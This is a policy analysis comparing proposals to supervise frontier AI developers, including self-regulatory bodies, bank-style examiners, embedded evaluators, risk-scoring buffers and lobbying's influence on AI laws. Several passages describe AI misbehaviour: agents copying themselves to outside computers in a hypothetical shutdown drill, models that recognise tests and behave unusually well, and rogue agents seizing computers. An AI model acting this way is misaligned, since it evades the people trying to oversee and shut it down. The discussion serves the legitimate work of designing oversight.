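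Thomas also expects rivals to want each other inspected, because some firm will always gain from strict enforcement of a particular rule. That incentive could fail in a body with perhaps a dozen members. If one developer pushes for a penalty against another, the second can retaliate the next year, so both may keep quiet. The Nasdaq dealers were rivals too, yet for years they kept a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. Thomas replies that the government and the public can watch a dozen firms much more easily than 3,000, which is true if outsiders can see what the firms are doing.

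### A supplement or a substitute?

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, former Treasury official Graham Steele (2026) accepts that an SRO could play a small part but says it can't replace public oversight. The campaign group Better Markets, quoted by Ramzanali and Lenhart, sees little evidence that FINRA can police brokers adequately even with the SEC behind it.

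The research on repeat offenders gives Better Markets some support, though Madoff's case shows that a government agency can fail just as badly. Steele's point is harder to answer. When FINRA punishes a broker for fraud, it is enforcing a decision Congress has already made, but Congress has not decided how much risk of a catastrophe an AI developer may take. Under an SRO, the developers would help to make that decision. Thomas's supervisor could overrule them, but it would have no legal standard for how safe AI must be.

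Nguyen and colleagues think an SRO could work if Congress settles several questions first. They want different people to write the safety standards and run the tests, and they want all the money for the standards to come from outside the industry. Companies could pay for shared testing tools. Thomas's charge on computing would not meet the condition on funding standards, because AI companies would end up paying much of it.

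They also want guaranteed access to models, because companies now grant it one release at a time under secrecy agreements. They warn that the body would be a prime target for spies because it would hold secrets from every frontier developer. FINRA has never faced that problem or had to test something as poorly understood as an AI model. An examiner can establish whether a broker forged a signature, but a model may have dangerous skills even if it passes a test for them.

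### Would the members keep rivals out?

Stigler's theory predicts that an industry will use regulation to exclude competitors, and SRO members would take part directly in writing the rules. Thomas answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of following the rules would make little difference to a newcomer. Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, thinks ordinary government regulation would protect the leading companies even more than an SRO would, but he still wants legal safeguards to stop an SRO from protecting a cartel.

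Thomas is right about cost, but members could exclude rivals in cheaper ways. For example, a rule might require developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could comply easily, but one that publishes its weights couldn't, because anyone may already have copied them. The rule might be a sensible response to a real danger, but it would also remove some of the members' cheapest competitors.

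Thomas partly deals with this by having the supervisor write the rules for models with published weights. He also doesn't let members set the membership threshold. But the SRO would decide whether American cloud companies could offer other foreign models, so its members would have some say over whether their Chinese rivals reached American customers.

### How much power can a private body have?

American courts limit the power Congress can give to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Under this "private nondelegation" doctrine, a government agency has to approve a self-regulatory body's rules, and some courts have suggested that the agency must also be able to change them.

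The doctrine affects punishments too. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Such a delay is tolerable for most brokers' offences, but it could be disastrous if an AI agent were breaking into other companies' computers. Thomas's April version would have let the SRO suspend a model itself. His July version leaves the suspension of released models mainly to the supervisor. This is legally safer and probably faster in an emergency.

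This also limits how well his plan would protect the SRO from political pressure. Thomas argues that the SRO's board would be the main protection, because presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. But the more control the courts require the supervisor to have over the SRO, the more a president can influence the SRO through the supervisor. Even if long terms protect the governors' jobs, the board's rules would still need approval from an official whom the president can fire.

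### Which features matter most?

Compulsory membership is essential, because the most careless developer could stay out of a voluntary body. It is not enough by itself, since FINRA membership is also compulsory and many advisers with misconduct records still work for member firms. A public majority on the board is not enough either, since FINRA had one while its arbitration system was favouring brokerage firms.

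Who picks the evaluators seems to matter more. Brokerage firms benefited from having a say in who judged them, just as Gujarat's factories did from hiring their own auditors. An AI body should therefore assign evaluators itself and leave companies no way to reject the strict ones. It should also publish its main findings, after removing details that would help an attacker. Publicity changed the Nasdaq dealers' behaviour faster than their own regulator had, and Google's approach of keeping audit reports confidential would lose that benefit.

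The supervisor needs enough expert staff to notice when the SRO is failing. The SEC had all the authority it needed over Madoff but didn't use it well, and complaints against investment advisers rose most where regulators had the fewest resources. Thomas proposes high salaries at the SRO, but much of his plan depends on a government agency that would still have to hire at government salaries.

Congress could also keep the high salaries and industry funding without giving the industry seats on the board. Thomas doubts that Congress would create such a regulator, but Congress came close in 2002. After the accounting fraud at Enron, it largely replaced the accountants' self-regulation with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private body with well-paid staff and compulsory funding from companies and brokers. The SEC appoints the board's five members, and no more than two can be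 accountants. Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whose governments let the board inspect them with those whose governments refused. Auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and doubts about whether clients would survive. The board's record suggests that a private regulator can recruit experts and change what firms do without letting the industry vote on its rules, though it isn't evidence about catastrophes.

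## Could AI developers be supervised as banks are?

Governments could probably adapt bank examinations to AI, but not capital requirements. An examiner who reads a company's records and questions its staff may notice a new danger before anyone has measured it. Capital requirements are based on records of past losses, which AI doesn't have, and they cover losses with money, which can't undo some kinds of harm. But examiners also need the power to stop a company's activities, which the outside evaluators working in one AI developer's offices don't have.

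### A ban with a way out

Peter Wills's proposal in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* starts with a law that would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. A company that refused to let officials in would have to stay below the threshold.

Supervisors would get regular reports on each AI developer's work, safety measures and test results. They could ask for more information about anything that worried them, read internal documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on meetings. They would also learn about models that a developer uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

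Supervisors would largely decide for themselves how to act on this information. Suppose they hear in a meeting that a developer lets an AI agent change the software that its other systems run on, with nobody checking the changes. No rule forbids this. The supervisors could first explain how a rival handles the same problem. If nothing improved, they could require changes, delay the company's next release or, in an extreme case, revoke its licence.

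Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would limit supervision to cases where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI qualifies because detailed rules would soon be out of date. Many of the worst risks are also still speculative, and supervision would let officials learn about the industry before imposing rigid requirements.

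He acknowledges that supervisors may defer to companies that pay far better than the government does, use their discretion arbitrarily, or drift into matters that other regulators handle. Their files would also attract hackers. Supervisors can also act too slowly even when they have the information and authority they need, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

### Five proposals from 2026

Wharton professors Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) made a similar case in *The Wall Street Journal* in May. Peter Conti-Brown also co-wrote the history of bank supervision that stresses examiners' discretion. The article argues that bank supervision is the best model for the leading AI labs because banks are too complex for legislation alone and change too much for one-time approval. *Experts Everywhere*, a post on the blog A Plebe's Site that attacks the idea, quotes the main details. Industry fees could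 fund the new supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily politics. The blogger objects that the government is bad at keeping secrets from Chinese spies, a worry that Wills partly shares.

Writing in the *Financial Times*, Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes proposed an AI oversight office whose examiners would work inside each frontier lab from the earliest stages of a model's design. He would move lead examiners to a different company every three years because AI changes quickly. The OCC, which supervises national banks, lets its lead examiners stay at one bank for up to five years.

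Hughes thinks the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill in Congress, falls short of this. It would make the largest developers hire federally certified evaluators for continuing safety reviews. He compares the evaluators' conflict of interest to that of the credit rating agencies before 2008. The factory auditors in Gujarat are an even closer parallel. Certification would keep out incompetent evaluators, but a company could still choose the most lenient of the competent ones.

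The framework Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October would go furthest. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. All charters would have to be renewed every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, after tests in isolated government facilities. Executives would certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury.

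The framework also covers union rights, copyright and the separation of AI companies from cloud businesses, so it would face much more opposition than a safety law. It isn't yet a bill and doesn't define "AI company". Banks get their federal charters from a regulator, but the framework would have Congress approve the largest AI charters. That is also risky, because it would give every large developer a strong reason to cultivate politicians.

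In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a voluntary version of bank-style supervision in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with continuing access much like an employee's.

| Proposal | Who chooses the inspectors | Who pays them | Can anyone stop a model? |
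|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | Government | Government | Supervisors can delay a release or revoke a licence |
| Conti-Brown and Werbach | Federal supervisor | AI companies, through fees | Presumably, if the supervisor has the powers of a bank examiner |
| Hughes | Federal oversight office | Left open | Examiners can make a company correct problems |
| FRONTIER Act | The company, from a certified pool | The company | The Commerce Secretary can, if catastrophe is imminent |
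| Jayapal | Federal charter authority | AI companies, through charter fees | Inspectors can order a shutdown |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | The company | Evaluators must be financially independent of the company | Evaluators can't |

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic has already tried part of bank-style supervision. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic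 fears leaks about model design because the evaluators may also work for its competitors.

METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a cut was unjustified. Less trusted evaluators get worse terms, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that does narrower reviews, still needs permission to publish.

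Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money. This is better than the old arrangement in Gujarat, where an honest auditor could lose a paying customer. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but it does depend on Anthropic for access. If it published a damaging report, it would lose no fee, but Anthropic might not invite it back, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

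Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him saying the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams. In 2014 the Fed assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banking groups. METR's team of six is a reasonable start by that standard, though it also has to invent methods that bank examiners have had generations to develop.

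The evaluators' lack of power matters more than their number. If they conclude that a training run is dangerous, they can tell Anthropic and later the public, but Anthropic decides whether to continue. State law could give their reports more force, because under California's SB 53 a large developer can be liable for breaking its own safety framework, and an evaluator inside the company is well placed to notice a breach.

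Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants not only embedded evaluators but also a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that includes embedded evaluators, testing, audits, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. OpenAI has also promised to accept embedded evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. If a law required embedded evaluators, a developer could no longer remove them.

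### What would a stress test look like?

Hughes wants every frontier developer to take a stress test like the ones the largest banks take. The test might simulate AI systems seizing control of a power grid or a payment network. The company's employees, who would not have seen the scenario beforehand, would have to show that they could override the systems or switch them off.

Suppose examiners run a drill in which a company's agents have started copying themselves to outside computers. The staff take 40 minutes to find and stop every copy. In an earlier trial inside a sealed network, the agents took only 15 minutes to make their first copy. The company fails the drill and has to improve its controls before it gives the agents more work.

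A timed shutdown test is more like a fire drill than a bank stress test. It gives examiners a shutdown time and a list of things that went wrong, which are useful even though they don't yield a capital requirement as the Fed's test does. Examiners can run it without knowing how likely an escape is or how much damage it would do, which they would need to know to copy the Fed's method.

The Fed publishes its scenarios, contrary to Hughes's claim that it keeps them secret so that banks can't rehearse. His argument for surprise is still sound for AI, since a company that knew the scenario could prepare its staff for that one emergency. But examiners would need a new scenario for each drill, and more realistic drills would be more likely to cause accidents.

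### Safety buffers for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for applying bank rules to AI developers. The two-layer scheme covers models that developers use internally.

Layer A is a reporting system. Company testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control. A government coordinator would rank the reports by urgency and pass them to expert groups with prepared responses, such as cutting a model off from the network. The coordinator would also look for problems that several companies share, which no single company would be able to see. If the same trick gets past two developers' safeguards in the same period, others may be vulnerable too.

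Layer B sets the safety buffers. Riskier models need more testing, more outside audits and tighter limits on what they may do. Three measures determine how strict these requirements are.

- Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong. ECAR = C × A × R, where C is the computing used to train it, A is its autonomy and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, and 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.
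- Cumulative red-team hours (CRTH) counts the time experts have spent attacking the model to find its faults. Each expert's hours are multiplied by one weight for independence and another for access to the model's inner workings.
- The alignment robustness score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta applies the measures to an imaginary research agent, Model X, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its autonomy is about 0.70 but could be as high as 0.85, because the company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use. Its reach is about 0.15 but could be as high as 0.25. The rule uses the higher figures, so a company that reveals less faces stricter requirements.

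The company's own testers spent 1,200 hours on Model X with full access, but their independence weight is 0.3, so they contribute 360 weighted hours. Outside contractors contribute 196 (400 × 0.7 × 0.7), and a government institute contributes 32 (80 × 1.0 × 0.4).

| Measure | Model X | Illustrative threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Top risk tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ | Top tier |
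| CRTH | 360 + 196 + 32 = 588 | At least 1,000 for the top tier | Not tested enough |
| ARS | 0.62 | At least 0.75 for the top tier | Not reliable enough |

Until an independent audit was complete, Model X would no longer be allowed to change code that other systems use. It could not gain new users or tools, and it would have less network access.

With the central estimates, ECAR would be only 3.15 × 10²⁵ and Model X would fall below the top tier. This gives the company a good reason to be open, which German banks lacked when they estimated their own borrowers' risk. Mehta still expects companies to try to game the measures, and suggests using standard tables to score autonomy and reach and having outsiders audit the scores.

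The company could still meet the testing threshold without any outsider seeing the model. Model X is 412 weighted hours short, and about 1,370 more hours from the company's own staff would cover the gap. Ten testers could do that in less than four weeks. Mehta wants to discount hours that repeat earlier tests, but a separate minimum for independent testing would be simpler.

The other problem is that autonomy and reach are scored relative to the industry leader. If a rival released a system with twice the reach of the current leader, Model X's upper estimate for reach would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Its ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵, below the top tier, although the model itself hadn't changed. If every developer doubled its systems' reach at once, no score would change. A measure meant to detect risk building up across an industry should use a fixed scale, which would avoid these effects.

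Mehta would also tighten the requirements for everyone when capabilities were advancing unusually fast, as bank regulators can when credit is booming. Officials would make that decision, prompted by an index of progress at the largest labs. The index relies partly on ECAR, so it could miss some of the growth that ECAR misses. All the thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has tried the system.

### Harm that nobody can price

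Researchers could compare German banks' risk estimates with actual defaults and show that the estimates were too low. No comparable record exists for checking whether a robustness score of 0.62 is too high. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no accounts to audit in this sense, and that investors and trading partners don't continually reprice a lab's risk as they do a bank's.

The best reply is that regulators can learn from near misses, as nuclear regulators do, and that AI agents were involved in several in 2026. Near misses show which safeguards fail, but not how often such a failure would end in catastrophe. Banking therefore offers a much weaker lesson for numerical requirements than for examiners, who can establish that a company ignored its own containment procedure without knowing the probability of disaster.

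Capital absorbs losses, and that function is harder to replace. Mehta's buffers are tests, audits and restrictions, which may make an accident less likely but do not cover the losses if one happens.

Governments can also step in after a bank fails. In the spring of 2023, regulators closed three American banks, which Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, ranks as the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history. The government responded by guaranteeing deposits. Mehta concedes that no official could do anything similar once a misaligned AI system had spread.

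Money may be able to repair much of the harm from AI. Amodei fears that rogue agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by taking over computers across the internet. If they did $200 billion of damage and their developer had $50 billion, its money would cover a quarter. A requirement to hold capital or insurance would be worth having for such cases, and it would give the developer's owners more to lose. But the lesson of bank capital doesn't apply to an engineered epidemic, because money can't bring back the dead. Regulators would have to rely entirely on prevention, which is an argument for giving examiners more power over AI than they have over banks.

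### What would developers get in return?

Banks accept supervision in return for deposit insurance, which lets them borrow cheaply from the public, and access to emergency loans from the central bank. A bank that lost its insurance would quickly lose its depositors, so regulators have a powerful threat. The government has no comparable benefit to withdraw from an AI developer.

Wills's ban would solve this by making permission to train a frontier model something a developer could lose. Nuclear operators similarly accept inspectors as a condition of operating. The government also has a similar stake in the risk, since the public would bear much of the cost of an AI catastrophe even if nobody had promised to cover it. The banking lesson applies to AI only if the law makes supervision compulsory, because a company under pressure from competitors can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, as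 Anthropic did from its promise to pause.

### Can examiners keep up?

Some models recognize when they are being tested and behave unusually well, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported in 2025. This makes stress tests less reliable and strengthens the case for examiners, such as embedded evaluators, who can look at how a company trained a model and what the model does in ordinary work. The problem affects the drill less than a test of the model alone, since the drill mainly tests the company's staff and off switch.

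The slowness of supervision is a more serious difficulty. Supervisors privately pressed Silicon Valley Bank for 16 months, but this was not enough to prevent its failure. Amodei thinks AI agents could go from embarrassing their developer to threatening the whole internet within six to twelve months. Even if he is wrong about the timing, examiners who worked as slowly as the bank's supervisors would often be discussing a model that the company had already replaced.

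The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), writing about AI in finance, thinks supervisors will need their own AI, connected directly to the systems of the firms they oversee. A supervisor of AI developers could similarly connect its AI to a developer's internal logs. It would then depend on AI for oversight, possibly on a model from one of the companies it supervised. The Centre recommends domestic or jointly developed systems to limit that dependence. Mehta's simpler remedy is to tighten controls automatically when a model crosses a danger threshold set in advance. The lesson from banking is weaker here because, although examiners' judgement is valuable for finding unfamiliar problems, a fixed trigger would be faster in an emergency.

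Most people who understand frontier models well enough to examine them work for the companies that build them. Money can solve part of this problem. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a FINRA-style body that would use industry funding to pay market wages and borrow staff from the labs to help write audit rules. The cost is manageable because there are so few frontier developers. Twenty examiners at each of five companies would cost $100 million a year at $1 million per examiner.

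But borrowed staff would bring their employers' outlook, and so might many of the people who joined for the money. Examiners recruited from a handful of labs would examine former colleagues, and some would hope to return to those labs. Bank regulators face this problem too, but they can hire from thousands of banks. The lesson from banking still applies if the government pays enough and imposes long cooling-off periods, though those periods would make the jobs harder to fill.

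### Rules across borders

A developer that disliked its supervisors could train its models in another country. Banks have done the equivalent, despite the Basel Committee's common standards.

Mehta proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Governments would agree on basic standards, and each would enforce them through its own agency, such as the EU's AI Office or Britain's AI Security Institute. The governments would recognize one another's supervision, and a public website would track each country's progress. Agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major power would remove much of developers' incentive to move to countries with weaker rules.

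An international committee of AI supervisors would probably work slowly and imperfectly, judging by the Basel Committee, which can't enforce its standards. It would also lack a common unit to bargain over, which capital ratios gave the Basel Committee's members.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) suggests the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model instead. The FATF sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its members review one another's laws and enforcement, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short. The FATF can't fine a country either, but banks elsewhere check payments to and from a listed country more closely or refuse them, because their own regulators may punish them for handling illicit money. Trade and borrowing become slower and more expensive for the listed country's firms, which then have a reason to press their government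 for reform.

Axios reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an American-led forum that would certify countries. For AI, the equivalent of access to the banking system would probably be access to advanced chips and cloud computing. Sellers would have to check buyers from an uncertified country more closely or turn them away. Mehta also suggests linking standards to export controls.

This threat would work best on smaller countries that want to host data centres. It would do little to the United States, which controls much of the supply. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Amodei wants to keep those restrictions while the two governments negotiate about safety. If China can't get the best chips no matter how careful its developers are, the threat of losing them gives it no extra reason to be careful.

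Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow AI progress and that Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is much less than a common standard, but it could begin the shared record of accidents that an international supervisor would need.

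## How much do AI companies shape the rules they will live under?

AI companies have a lot of influence over AI policy, but nobody has yet shown that they have captured it. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, influence counts as capture only if the industry used it to move policy away from the public interest. Google, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have all proposed ways for governments to oversee companies like theirs, and officials could learn something from each plan.

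### Seventeen interviews and a hundred news stories

AI companies do much of their persuading in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) turned to people who had observed it. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at American and European think tanks. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

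Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting as a way AI companies shape policy, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss. For example, companies warn that regulation would help China win the AI race, or publish their own safety policies and offer them as a model for the law. California's SB 53 fits this pattern because it made such policies compulsory for large developers.

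In thirteen interviews, interviewees mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and in ten they mentioned the industry's influence on academics, who often need its money and computing power. In nine they mentioned information management. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because officials can't win those arguments.

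Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, while rules that shut out competitors came up in only three interviews. Most also thought that American AI policy had not been captured, though very little such policy existed in early 2024. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals, so even the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is hard to apply. The sample wasn't random, and interviews can't show how much any of these methods changed a law.

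Later studies have not closed that gap. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This is good evidence of who got to describe the problem, but it doesn't show what the senators would have done after hearing from other people.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 tactics and found 249 examples of them in 100 news articles. That total is a poor measure of capture. A quarter of the articles came from a collection researchers had shared with one another, and lobbying appeared in 40 percent of these but in 3 percent of the rest, which came from Reuters. Two people labelled each article, and before discussing their differences they agreed completely on 21 articles and chose no labels in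 common on 35. Birhane and colleagues also count hype and breaches of copyright law as tactics of capture, although a company can break a law without influencing it.

The evidence on staff moves is mostly anecdotal. An aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for softer European rules. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of the revolving door in the articles they reviewed, six of them American. Neither study counts moves between AI labs and the government institutes that test their models, which would be the closest parallel to bank examiners taking jobs at banks.

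### Money for lobbyists and candidates

Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in the headline is a campaign group's total, which is higher partly because the companies use different accounting methods. Anthropic registered to lobby only in 2023, and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) put its spending at $50,000 or more in the third quarter of that year.

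These sums are still ordinary for the technology industry. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter on lobbying, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). A company that lists a bill in its filings may support it or oppose it, and its spending doesn't show that the lobbying changed anything, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

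The industry put much more money into elections. Two networks of super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and other advocates of AI safety |
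| Aim | Light national rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost even though his side spent almost twice as much on the race. Voters may not have known that the race involved AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned to run advertisements about subjects such as immigration and the economy instead of AI.

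OpenAI and Anthropic stress that they are independent of these groups. But Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million Public First had raised. OpenAI's link to the other network is less direct. Brockman is a major donor, and OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

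Election spending can also affect legislation without changing who wins. A legislator who expects a safety bill to attract $8 million of hostile advertising may never introduce it, and a study that compares winners with losers would miss this effect. In the midterms, the two big AI networks between them funded both sides of the regulation debate, and AI money paid for much of the spending on each side. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group for AI safety, however, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

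### What happened to the drafts

Comparing early versions of a law with the final one is a better way to look for influence. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, companies pressed for a broad exemption for openly published models and for a higher computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. According to Wei and colleagues, senior European Commission members held 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI that year with the industry. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving the most general models to codes of conduct.

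The final Act kept binding duties for these models, with lighter duties for many open ones, so the companies got only part of what they wanted. Other businesses objected too. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes an open letter in which more than 160 executives, from firms such as Siemens, Renault and Carrefour, warned about the Act's costs. Most of those firms would buy advanced AI rather than build it.

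The EU has since become friendlier to the industry. Birhane and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025. The next month the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. But the duties for general-purpose models and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on time.

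California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the size of a model rather than the danger of its use.

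Its successor, SB 53, does not require an audit. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. The company would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. New York's RAISE Act also became milder. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes a version awaiting the governor's signature that would have banned the release of "high-risk models", but the final law has no such ban.

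California and New York both ended up with weaker laws than their legislatures first passed, and large developers had lobbied for the changes. This doesn't prove that the lobbying worked, because Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was reasonable and New York had a good reason to match California. Even if the lobbying did cause the changes, this would be weak capture, since the public is probably better off with these laws than with none. The trend also partly reversed in 2026, when Illinois passed the yearly audit requirement that California had dropped.

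Nvidia's chip exports come closer to meeting the test. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues (2026) report that by the following May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Policy clearly moved in the direction Nvidia had lobbied for, but people still disagree about whether the sales serve the public interest. Supporters think they keep China dependent on American technology, while many members of both parties think they strengthen a rival's military.

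### Anthropic writes a bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress its own draft of a federal AI safety law. The draft builds on a framework the company published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers developers of very large models if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents.

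The draft is much more cautious about letting the government stop a model than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill already before the House.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Grounds | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes control | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
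| Who evaluates developers | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the company may pay | Federally certified evaluators whom the company hires |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides only weaker state laws, in the version that one sponsor is preparing |

The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this, because in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Any company would want a judge to check such an order, and a hearing is a reasonable protection against an official with a grudge. But a hearing would take time, which is a serious drawback if an AI agent is already copying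 itself to other computers.

Evaluators would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk, and their pay could not depend on their findings. But if companies can choose their evaluators, a strict evaluator could still lose the customer, as honest auditors could in Gujarat.

The draft bill's override of state laws could matter even more. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists public risk disclosures, third-party audits and reports of critical incidents among the state rules the draft would replace. These are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress* says the override contradicts what Anthropic wrote in June, that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The two conflict only if the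 draft isn't a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The draft also seems narrower than the framework. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework named four kinds of catastrophic risk, including AI that speeds up the development of AI. The draft's grounds for halting a model do not include this risk, although Amodei has since called for legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

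### Why would a company ask for rules?

AI companies that ask for regulation may sincerely want it. Their engineers know the models better than anyone else, and a developer that already spends heavily on safety has less to fear from careless rivals if the law makes them spend too. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study thought some companies genuinely wanted to protect public safety. Another suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, so that they would have nothing new to do while their competitors caught up.

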